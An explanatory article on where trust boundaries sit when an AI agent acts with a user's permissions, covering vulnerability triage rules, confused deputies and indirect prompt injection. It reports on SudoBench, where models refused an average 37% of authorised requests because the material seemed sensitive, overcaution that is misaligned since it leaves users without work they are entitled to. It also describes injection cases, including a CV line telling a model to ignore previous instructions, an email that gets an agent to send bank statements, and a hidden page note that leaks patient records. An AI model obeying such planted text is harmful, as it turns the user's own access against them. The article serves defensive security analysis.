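# Where the Trust Boundary Sits When an AI Agent Acts with a User's Full Permissions

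## What does it mean for an AI agent to act with a user's permissions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer). The term has no settled definition yet. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that pursues a user's goals with external tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model calls those tools in a loop.

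Many agents run on the user's computer, under the user's account. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming tools, are well-known examples. Such an agent can generally open the same files and run the same programs as the user. It also takes in a great deal of text written by other people, through email, web pages and software, and a language model may act on a sentence in that text as if the user had typed it. Someone without the user's password can then influence what happens inside the account. Computer security has long relied on a boundary between people with access to an account and people without it, and agents make it hard to say where that boundary is.

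### Accounts, processes and permissions

An account is an identity on a computer or an online service, and a permission is a rule that lets an account do a particular thing to a particular resource, such as read a file. A process is a running program. When a user opens a text editor, the operating system starts a process and attaches the user's account to it. The system then checks each request from the editor against the account's permissions, and any process that the editor starts inherits the same account. The system does not check whether the user wanted a file opened or knows that the editor is opening it.

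For example, Claude Code on Linux keeps its access keys in a file with mode 0600, according to Anthropic's security documentation. This setting stops other ordinary accounts on the machine from reading or changing the file, but any other program the owner runs can normally open it.

Authority is broader than permission because it covers everything a person or program can cause to happen, directly or through others. For example, a colleague without permission to open a user's salary file still has the authority to learn what is in it if the user emails a copy to anyone who asks.

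A trust boundary separates two sides that do not deserve equal trust, so the system checks requests that cross it. Examples include the line between two accounts on one machine and the login page of a bank. A threat model is a statement of which attackers and attacks a product should withstand, and which it need not. The makers of a laptop's lock screen might include a thief who picks up the machine but leave out a relative who knows the password, because a lock screen cannot stop that relative, who may still be dangerous.

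### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The agent sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the agent carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

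The model has no permissions of its own. It only produces text, often on a company's servers. The agent program on the laptop, which runs as an ordinary process under the user's account, turns that text into commands. The prompt grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an email the agent read at the second step is still in the model's input at the fortieth, unless the agent has condensed the conversation to save space.

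Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the agent has access to the project folder and the terminal. It says of the terminal, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Users can add browser control and outside services. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user started it. Anthropic acknowledges that this boundary is only a prompt, and that a shell command the user approves "can still write anywhere your user account can". Users who want the operating system to restrict such commands have to turn on sandboxing, a separate setting.

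Agents can gain more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent in the standard's format, and it can run remotely or on the user's machine. The MCP project's guide to local servers uses the example of a server that adds tools to read, create, move and search for files. In a configuration file, the user lists the folders that the server may use. The guide warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and so can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. The server's own code therefore has to enforce the folder list, because the account's permissions extend well past it. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers are outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

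The prompt also includes each tool's description, so whoever wrote the server wrote some of the model's input. These servers are common. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though that is not the number of people using them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of recruiting software that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. OpenAI's *Understanding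 prompt injections* (2025) describes a case with higher stakes, in which a user asks an agent to reply to the night's email and one of the messages leads it to find bank statements in the mailbox and send them to the attacker. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies warned of phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

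Confusion between data and commands is an old engineering problem. Telephone networks once carried voices and switching commands on the same channel, so a caller could whistle a command into the phone. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this was fixed in the 1980s by Signaling System 7, a standard that gave the commands their own channel. Databases had a similar weakness, because they could run what a visitor typed into a form as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data.

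A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, a stranger's email and its own earlier output as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes as numbers. Developers label the parts of this sequence. Codex gives each item a role and ranks the system's instructions above the user's, and other agents have a role for tool output, which the model should treat as information and never as instructions. But the labels are also part of the sequence. The model learned during training how much weight to give them, and nothing outside the model ensures that it gives them enough.

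Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations, so that only the tags could distinguish one example from another. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The result therefore depended mainly on the style of the text, and the tags had little effect.

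That conversation ran on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but in other models, text written in a user's style also registered mostly as user text even inside tool tags. The confusion also affected behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The study only covered attacks on models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier. Newer models may use the tags better, but that would still be learned behaviour.

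Training could in principle keep narrowing the gap. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that it cannot guarantee to close it. Suppose an observer looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

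error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer is still wrong once in a hundred. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because words like "you" and "write" occur in instructions and data alike and get the same numbers in both. For the deeper layers, which take context into account, Pant and colleagues assumed an overlap.

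The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that determines which tools to call, and that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding a message. A defence that works only inside this calculation therefore cannot guarantee perfect protection. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed, and the rate could be very low. It also does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

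Researchers are still developing learned ways to separate instructions from data. *LTBD* (2026), for instance, adds four trained markers around the trusted instruction and the untrusted data and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Markers and labels are useful, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they "do not create a hard security boundary".

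Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in what it reads, so a developer could not simply forbid this. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of one entry in a project's issue tracker, and the agent finds that the entry depends on a second one and summarises both. Installation notes in downloaded software are also instructions from a stranger, and the user usually wants the agent to follow them. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

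### Ana's laptop

Suppose a user, Ana, runs an agent under the account she uses for everything on her laptop. The agent reads her email, edits her files, runs shell commands and works in her browser, where she is already logged in to the sites she uses. It receives text from several kinds of people.

| Whose text | How it reaches the agent | What the writer could do to Ana's account before she had the agent |
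|---|---|---|
| Ana | She types requests | Anything the account permits |
| Email senders | The agent reads her inbox | Put a message in the inbox and try to talk her into opening an attachment or giving up a password |
| Website authors | The agent opens their pages | Run scripts within the browser's limits and try to deceive her |
| Authors of code she downloads | The agent reads their files and documentation | Nothing until she ran the code; after that, anything the account permits |

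Leaving software flaws aside, an email sender could do harm only by getting Ana to act, as in phishing. Website authors could run code on her machine, but browsers confine it. For example, the same-origin policy restricts which page data a script from elsewhere can read. Authors of downloaded code could do much more, but only if Ana ran it. A program she starts inherits her permissions, as the MCP file server does. A README file, the page of notes that comes with most software, could do nothing by itself.

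Now the agent reads all of this, and reading may be enough for an injected instruction to take effect. The damage then depends on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with little effect on a tightly confined agent could expose private data if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials, as Ana's does.

Suppose a stranger's email gets the agent to copy a file from Ana's laptop and send it away. By the operating system's checks, nobody has crossed a boundary, because a process under Ana's account opened a file that Ana may open. Security teams usually decline to treat an attack as a vulnerability if the attacker must already control the user's account, and every step of this attack happened within Ana's. But the stranger never controlled her account and has no more permission on the laptop than before. The stranger gained authority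 through the agent, which security researchers would call a confused deputy because it used its own authority for someone who lacked it. It is therefore unclear whether the email's author should count as inside or outside Ana's account.

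## Why do security teams exclude attacks that start inside the user's account?

Security teams exclude these attacks because someone who already controls an account gains nothing from one more flaw inside it. Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, explains this reasoning in a long series of blog posts, most of them about reports sent to Microsoft. Many share the title *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The hatchway stands for a security barrier, and the people who send these reports describe what an attacker could do once past it but not how the attacker would get past it.

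### Chen's cases

The plainest examples involve administrators, whose accounts can change almost anything on a computer. Chen (2010) considered a report of a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it, in a kernel driver. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so an attack there can take over the whole machine. Only an administrator could trigger this bug, however. Chen agreed that it needed fixing but did not count it as a security bug, because an administrator can do the same damage directly.

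Another report concerned a DLL, a library of code that Windows programs load as they run. The finder pointed out that a program would load a malicious DLL from system32, a Windows folder that only administrators can write to. Chen wrote in a 2020 post that the attacker therefore "got from administrator to… administrator". The finder objected that nearly all malware obtains administrator rights early on. Chen replied that this made no difference, because an administrator could switch off any defence the program had.

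In July 2026 Chen described a report that an attacker could disable two security features by editing the Windows registry, a database of settings. Only administrators can edit those settings, which exist so that administrators can decide the security policy. He compared the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

The same reasoning covers ordinary accounts. A 2023 report describes an attacker who edits a settings file in the user's own folder, so that a program reading the file runs the attacker's command. Chen (2023) assessed the report by asking, as he usually does, who the attacker is, who the victim is, and what the attacker has gained. Only the user or an administrator can edit that file. A user who does so is attacking their own account, and an administrator can attack any user anyway. Someone with that access could more easily put a script in the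 Startup folder, where Windows would run it at the next login.

A harder case involved User Account Control (UAC), the Windows feature that asks for consent before a program runs with administrator rights. A finder noticed that Task Manager could acquire these rights without a prompt and then start other programs with them. Chen considered two cases in *Creating an object on the other side of the airtight hatchway* (2017). If the user will follow the malware's instructions, the malware can simply ask for approval without using Task Manager. If the malware operates Task Manager by itself, it can open the privileged window, but Windows stops it from pressing any buttons there. Chen concluded that creating something privileged is a security problem only if the attacker can control it or if its mere presence does harm.

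Security teams treat these attacks differently once the effects reach another person. One finder set text files on his own account to open with a program that crashes, and Chen, in *Dubious security vulnerability* (2025), replied that users are free to make their own lives miserable. He added that the finder might have found a real vulnerability if a standard user could change the setting for other users. Tavis Ormandy (2022), a security researcher, made the same distinction on the Full Disclosure mailing list in an argument over a crash in the Windows command prompt. He wrote that nobody disputed that "you can 'attack' yourself".

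### The rule as a test

The exclusion amounts to a test of what the attacker gains. Let A be the set of actions an attacker can cause before the attack, and B the set of actions the attacker can cause after it. Let P be the actions that a declared boundary should deny to that attacker. A report describes a vulnerability only if

(B \ A) ∩ P ≠ ∅

B \ A is the set of actions in B but not in A, which is the authority the attacker gained. The condition holds if at least one of these actions is also in P. The sets include every action an attacker can cause, so a bug that lets an attacker make a privileged program delete a file counts as a gain, even if the attacker's own permissions stay the same.

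Suppose malware is already running as Ana, the laptop owner from the previous section, and it edits a settings file so that one of her programs runs a command. Before the edit, the malware could read her files, send them to a stranger, alter her programs and run commands. Running one more command as Ana gives it no new abilities, so B equals A and the report fails the test.

Stealing the passwords saved in her browser gives the same result, because they were already in A, although the theft looks more serious. Microsoft Edge encrypts saved passwords on the disk. But *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, by the Edge security team, explains that Windows lets one ordinary program insert code into another that the same user is running. Malware can therefore collect the passwords from memory as the browser retrieves them.

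Whether an attack exposes a vulnerability depends on what access the attacker started with. If the malware reached Ana's laptop through a flaw in her browser, the attacker started out controlling only a website, which could run scripts within the browser's limits, and ended with everything her account permits, so that flaw is a vulnerability. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, applies the same test to malicious extensions. It counts adding one to a user's browser as a security bug only if the attacker can do it without direct access to the user's profile, even though the user ends up with the same extension either way.

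Now suppose Ana shares the laptop with Ben, who has a standard account, and a flaw in Windows lets Ben become an administrator. He could already use his own files and programs, but now he can also read Ana's files, install software for everyone and turn off protections. Microsoft has declared a boundary between users, so this flaw is a vulnerability. In its severity classification for Windows, Microsoft rates such flaws as Important, the second-highest of four levels. The same document excludes cases where an administrator exploits a memory bug, on the grounds that they raise no security concerns "by definition".

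### What counts as a declared boundary

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* sets out which trust boundaries the company defends in Windows, which it calls "security boundaries". Microsoft intends to issue a security update for a reported flaw if the flaw is severe enough and violates the goal or intent of a boundary, or of a security feature that Microsoft has undertaken to defend. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a fix for a later version of Windows. The document lists ten boundaries, and a component that is not on the list is not a boundary. Five of the ten are directly relevant to a computer like Ana's.

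| Boundary | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| User | One user reading or changing another's data without authorisation |
| Process | An unauthorised program reading or changing another program's code and data |
| AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for apps | A program in the sandbox reaching anything outside it beyond its granted permissions |
| Web browser | A website breaking the same-origin policy or tampering with the browser itself |
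| Kernel | A program without administrator rights reading or changing the core of Windows |

None of these protects Ana from an ordinary program that runs as Ana. The process boundary only applies to unauthorised programs, and Windows normally lets one user's programs access each other. Microsoft also states that there is no security boundary between an administrator and the kernel, so the driver bug does not cross one.

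User Account Control (UAC) in Windows shows that whether a security team excludes an attack can depend on what the vendor has declared to be a security boundary. Many people use an account that belongs to the administrators group. Windows runs most of their programs with limited rights, and UAC is supposed to get their consent before a program gets more. Malware that avoids the prompt ends up with more authority than it started with. Microsoft nevertheless lists UAC as "defense in depth", meaning an extra obstacle whose bypasses it does not promise to fix.

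One reason is technical. According to Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, the limited and privileged programs run under the same account and share its folders and settings, which gives the limited programs many ways to influence the privileged ones. A public collection lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC. The Project Zero researcher had known of a potential bypass for years but saw "no point reporting it" because UAC was not a boundary.

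Microsoft designed a replacement, Administrator protection, which runs privileged programs under a separate hidden account. Microsoft once described it as "a new security boundary" and promised to fix any reported security bugs. Project Zero tested it before release and found nine ways around it, all of which Microsoft fixed. But in the release notes for *August 27, 2026—KB5120998*, Microsoft wrote that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary", although a bypass gives malware the same power under either description.

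Microsoft still fixes some bypasses despite the change of label. In June 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed *CVE-2026-42829*, a bypass of Administrator protection with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, and identified the Windows builds that fixed it. But a company that declares few boundaries will have few vulnerabilities by this test, so a rejected report may reflect the company's choice of boundaries more than the harm an attacker could do.

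### What the rule is good for

Excluding these attacks helps most directly with triage, the sorting of incoming reports. Security teams receive many reports in which the attacker has already won before the described attack begins. Chen's September 2010 post quotes one that opened with "On a compromised machine, you can…", and in July 2026 he found that he had written up the same kind of report twice because it arrives so often. AI has added to the load, and Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* complains that long AI-generated reports take its experts a lot of time to understand and close. A published rule lets a team reject such reports quickly and tells researchers in advance what to look for. Microsoft (2018) gave this as a reason for publishing its criteria.

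The rule also directs repairs to the right place. If an attacker can plant a file in Ana's folders from outside, the flaw is in whatever let the file in. Changing one program that reads the file would leave every other program exposed. Chen made this point when a reader suggested that an attacker might set another user's files to open with a program that copies them somewhere the attacker can read them. He answered that any way for an unprivileged user to read those files would be the vulnerability, and that the different ways of getting a program to run were a distraction.

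Finally, the rule keeps software makers from promising protection they cannot provide. In the June 2018 draft of its criteria, Microsoft asked whether a flaw would violate "a promise made by a security boundary", as The Register reported in *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018). Chromium does not promise protection against a person who has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's privileges. Such a person can replace parts of Chrome, change its settings and read any of the user's data, and no application can reliably prevent this. Chromium applies the same reasoning to infected machines, where the attacker may be far away but their code "can do anything you can do". It advises people to use screen locks, disk encryption and a separate account for each person, which can keep others out of the user's account.

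Under this test, Chromium may still accept a report if someone with local access can abuse Chrome or its updater to gain higher privileges on the computer, because Chrome has then helped the attacker cross an operating system boundary.

### Is the account the right thing to protect?

An older objection is that these boundaries protect the wrong things. In the blog post *Privilege escalation vulnerabilities don't really matter*, wheybags (2024) argues that flaws which grant administrator rights are rarely worth worrying about, because malware in a user's account on a personal computer can already take the emails, photos, passwords and banking details stored there. The post applies the same argument to servers. The account that runs a web service must be able to log in to the customer database, so an attacker who takes over that account can get the customers' data.

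Part of the reply is that attackers still gain from administrator rights. These rights expose other people's files on a shared computer and other services on a shared server, although wheybags considers such machines uncommon. Microsoft points out that they also let malware turn off security features without the user's knowledge. Google Project Zero reports that malware regularly uses known UAC bypasses, which attackers would have little reason to include if the extra rights were useless.

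The objection is still right that the loss is large. A thief with Ana's photos and bank details has done most of the harm she fears. The test remains valid, though, because its only purpose is to establish whether a particular flaw gave the attacker something new. The objection is a reason to draw more boundaries inside the account, so that one bad program cannot reach everything. Browsers already do this for websites, and AppContainer does it for some apps.

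### Who chooses the actions inside the account?

The exclusion also assumes that everything that happens inside an account is chosen by the user or by someone who has already taken control of it. Its defenders seldom state this assumption, but a security team needs it to treat the account's powers as the attacker's starting point. If an outsider can cause an action in the account without the user choosing it and without taking over the account, the starting point A must be the smaller set of things the outsider could do beforehand.

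For most software the premise is reasonable. A text editor does not carry out the instructions in a letter, so a stranger's words normally take effect only if a person decides to act on them. Chen relied on such a decision when a finder proposed emailing someone a shortcut that runs the crashing program. Windows would first remind the recipient that the file came from the internet and tell them to run it only if they trust the sender. The Chromium project likewise lets users run scripts on the pages they visit and does not count it as a flaw when they knowingly do so.

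The premise has failed in at least one case. Edge used to save the installer for one of its features temporarily in the user's Downloads folder, where websites can also put files. An attacker could therefore have a website download a malicious library named `version.dll`, and a program that later ran from the folder and needed a library of that name would load it. The attacker had never controlled the account, and the user had not chosen to run the library. The Edge team agreed with the person who reported the problem that it was a bug, and attributed it to Edge's use of the Downloads folder for its installer.

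The Edge flaw required a particular file name, a particular folder and a program that happened to look there. An agent that reads email and runs commands can act on a stranger's text as part of its normal work, so an attacker who sends an email may start with far less access than Ana's account has. Chromium accepts that some indirect prompt injections may be security issues, but agent makers have rejected reports by relying on the exclusion for attacks that start inside the user's account.

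## What does an attacker gain when an agent reads the attacker's text?

An attacker whose text steers an agent can use the user's permissions. The agent already holds those permissions and acts on the attacker's text, so the attacker needs neither the user's password nor a flaw in the operating system. A program misused this way is called a confused deputy, and Norm Hardy described an early case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

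### The compiler at Tymshare

Hardy calls his story nearly true. It is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. They started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`, where SYSX was the directory that held the compiler. They could also specify a file to receive debugging output.

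Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. For this they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system let the compiler open it for writing because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

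The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the output code before SYSX existed, and some people had legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the output code was correct until the engineers added the licence, and they had no reason to look at the output code then.

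He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and no way to keep them apart. It should have used the licence only for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. But its request to open a file contained only a name, and the operating system granted the request if either source was enough. Security researchers call this ambient authority, which a program has merely because of how it runs and uses without naming the permission concerned.

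Tymshare's first fix was a command that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not involve files. The rule for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant permission to use it. When installing the compiler, the engineers would give it a capability for the statistics file. Customers would hand over a capability for their output file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to hand over, so the compiler would not need to check anything.

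Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. He reports that the company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, which record who may use each resource, because capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms. He was describing his own company's product, but the argument about the compiler does not depend on how well KeyKOS performed.

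### The browser as a deputy

The web has a version of this problem in which the deputy has no more rights than its user. Suppose Ana, the laptop owner from the earlier sections, logs in to her bank. The bank gives her browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies her session, and browsers have traditionally attached such cookies to every request they send to the site. Ana then opens a hostile page that makes her browser submit the bank's transfer form. The request arrives with Ana's cookie, so the bank sends the money.

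This attack is called cross-site request forgery. *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for Ana, using her logins, but also for every website whose pages it displays, and nothing in a request shows whether Ana or a website initiated it. The bank's usual defence is to put an unguessable secret in its genuine form and reject requests without it. Like a capability, the secret carries the permission with the request. The hostile page cannot supply the secret because it cannot read the bank's page.

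Web developers treat request forgery as a vulnerability even though the browser only sends what Ana could have sent herself. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* explains that websites treat the browser as the user's deputy, and the attack makes it send requests the user did not intend. *ACLs Don't* (2009) attributes the fault to lost information. An access list cannot support correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the messages do not carry the necessary facts. The bank can see that a request came from Ana's browser, but not that another site's page caused it.

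### Two problems with one name

Writers on AI agents use "confused deputy" for two problems that need different checks. In one, the agent has more rights than the person instructing it, as the compiler does. In the other, the agent has exactly its user's rights, as the browser does, but a third party directs it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve the term for an agent with more rights than its user. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (x, y) is in R if x may access y. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user and

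(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work.

Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this. The assistant had a tool that fetched a patient's history by number without checking who was asking. A logged-in patient, number 1, asked for another patient's history and got it. The testers then added a line to the model's instructions that limited it to the current patient's records, and the model refused the same request. But when they gave it a web page with a hidden note that a study required patient 2's records, the model fetched them. The testers fixed this by changing the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's. They also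 offered a shorter version in which the model supplies no number and the tool always fetches the current patient's record.

Attackers have already exploited a missing check of this sort. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how they asked Meta's AI support assistant to send account-recovery messages to email addresses they controlled. The attacks began around 17 April 2026 and lasted until early June, and Meta notified at least 20,225 people that their accounts had been compromised. Meta said that the AI tool worked as intended and blamed separate code, which did not verify that the address belonged to the account. The recovery system could reset passwords that the requesters had no right to reset, and a check of the requester would have stopped them.

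Such a check does not protect Ana when an email causes her agent to send her bank statement to a stranger. Ana is allowed to open the statement, so (Ana, statement) is in R and the condition for a confused deputy is false. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The check would also fail to protect the patient if the repaired medical assistant could send email and the hidden note asked for the patient's own record.

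Siu and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection and give it a separate condition with two parts. The agent must have followed an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task. The second part exempts instructions the user wants followed. For example, a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated website, but following it serves the task of cooking dinner.

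Who counts as the requester matters more than the name. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: one party lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the party sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a consequence. The stolen bank statement meets all four conditions if the party is the sender of the email, but not if the party is Ana, because she has the privilege.

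| Deputy | Who directs it | Whose permissions it uses | Would checking the user's permissions stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | Its user | The compiler's licence for SYSX | Yes |
| Quarkslab's medical assistant | The patient, or a page the patient gives it | The tool's access to every record | Yes |
| Ana's browser | A hostile website | Ana's login at the bank | No |
| Ana's agent | The sender of an email | Ana's account | No |

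### What the sender of an email gains

The test from the previous section compares what an attacker can cause before an attack (A) with what the attacker can cause after it (B). Without the agent's help, someone who emails Ana can only try to persuade her. If a sentence in the email can get her agent to reply with a bank statement attached, B includes obtaining that statement, so the sender has gained authority.

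Malware that already runs as Ana gains nothing from the same trick. It could write the same sentence into a file that the agent will read, and the agent might send the same statement, but the malware could have sent the statement itself. A security team that dismisses the email attack because the agent runs as the user is wrongly assuming that the email's sender, like the malware, already has Ana's permissions.

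An attacker who writes a software project can include a README that gets Ana's agent to run a command. This gives the attacker something new if Ana asked the agent to look through the project before she decides whether to run it. If she was about to run the project anyway, the attacker would soon have had everything her account permits, even without that command.

One objection is that the action was in A from the start, because the sender could always have asked Ana for the statement, and phishing does sometimes work. But security teams treat a user's informed decision, as with Chen's emailed shortcut, differently from an attack that needs no decision, and Ana made no decision about the bank statement. She did decide to let an agent handle her email, and the disagreement is about whether that general decision covers everything the agent does afterwards.

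The test also requires a declared boundary. Microsoft could correctly say that the email crossed none of the boundaries it declares for Windows. The agent's maker must decide for itself whether its product should stop an email's sender from directing the agent. If the maker doesn't promise to do so, the report can fail the test even though the sender has gained just as much.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, offer a definition that covers both the employee who asks for salaries and the sender of the email. An action escalates privilege if

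some party u influenced the action, and u does not have permission for it

An attacker who only uses authority they already hold escalates nothing, so the definition agrees with the account exclusion about malware.

This definition is strict, however. Suppose a client emails Ana to move a meeting to three o'clock, and Ana asks her agent to update her calendar. The client influenced the change, so the update counts as escalation unless Ana has given the client permission to edit her calendar. The update is harmless under the definition from Siu and colleagues, because it serves the task Ana set.

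Theirs is closer to what Ana wants, but someone or something has to judge which actions serve her task. This is difficult even in one of their own examples, where a recipe page tells a shopping agent to pay with a particular card. They consider this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also say the payment serves the shopping task, so it does not meet their formal condition for an injection.

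### Limiting the agent to its user's rights

In *AI Agents Security*, software developer Oren Eini proposes that companies stop trying to make their agents trustworthy and give each agent only the rights of the user it represents. In his example, an online shop's agent can read the current customer's invoices and search the product catalogue, as the customer can. To change anything, it must go through the same interface and checks as other requests. A customer who persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's orders gets nothing, because the agent has no access to them.

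Eini describes this as putting agents "on the other side of the security hatch", an echo of Chen's airtight hatchway. Any harm that a user causes with clever prompts then falls only on that user. This fully solves the problem of an agent with more rights than its user. The shop no longer needs the model to refuse anything, because (agent, target) is in R only if (user, target) is too.

A reader of the post objected that customers' agents would also read other people's text, such as product reviews and sellers' descriptions, which could hijack an agent and make it act on the customer's behalf. Eini broadly agreed, but added that the damage is limited to the actions the shop makes available, and that the shop can validate each one. For instance, if a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol, the code that adds items to the cart should refuse, whatever the model does.

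In reply to another reader, he had distinguished a risk to the user from a risk to the system. When a grandmother buys gift cards for a caller posing as her grandson, she has a problem but her bank does not. If the caller could fool the bank's teller the same way, the bank would have a problem too.

The distinction is useful for the shop, which can protect its other customers and its own records without solving prompt injection. But it doesn't protect a customer whose agent reads a hostile review. The grandmother at least heard the request and decided to pay, whereas the customer may never see the review. The argument is weaker still on a personal laptop. Limiting Ana's agent to her account protects Ben, who has another account on the same machine. But nearly everything else of value on the laptop belongs to Ana, so the "user risk" that Eini sets aside is most of the risk. Another reader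 raised a similar concern about users such as bank staff and developers, whose own permissions give them broad access to a company's systems.

### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy could repair the compiler because it took a file name at one known point, where a capability could replace the name. Ana's request to answer last night's email has no such point, because the agent chooses files, recipients and words as it works, from a prompt that mixes her request with other people's text. When an email asks for "the latest statement", the sender supplies the name and the agent supplies the permission, the separation Hardy blamed for the loss of the billing records. Replacing the agent's general access with one capability for the mailbox and another for the documents folder would not prevent this, because the email could lead the agent to use both. Capabilities help only if the agent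 holds few of them, and choosing them for an open-ended task is a separate problem.

The task also requires the agent to act on what it reads. Ana gave her agent the job of dealing with requests that arrive by email, so she cannot have it ignore them all. A bank, by contrast, can reject every transfer that starts on another website, because genuine transfers start from its own form.

To tell a wanted request from an attack, a system would have to know which text caused an action, who wrote it, and whether the action serves the user's task. Siu and colleagues treat these three checks as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate. They regard identifying the text that caused an action as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They say that asking the model which instruction it followed is promising, but that its explanation might be a rationalisation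 after the fact.

Even a model that understood text perfectly could not always tell from the text whether a requested action is authorised. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove this with two cases in which the model sees exactly the same words. In one, the document's author has permission for the requested action, and in the other, an attacker wrote the document. A fixed rule that considers only the words and the user's request must give the same answer in both cases, so it either allows an unauthorised action or refuses an authorised one. Information about who wrote the document has to come from outside the model.

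Supplying that fact helps, but models do not use it reliably. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of workplace requests. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send someone a list of a client's contacts, and a label identifies the memo's author as either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. The model passes only if it sends the list when the author is the colleague and does not when the author is the outsider. Other pairs instead vary what the user is permitted to do.

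Without labels or a list of permissions, the two halves of each pair were identical, and the models passed 5.8% of pairs through random variation. With both labels and a list, they passed 49%. They still failed to carry out an average of 37% of authorised requests, often because the material seemed sensitive, so blocking every unauthorised action would raise the score only to 63%. The tests took place in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better.

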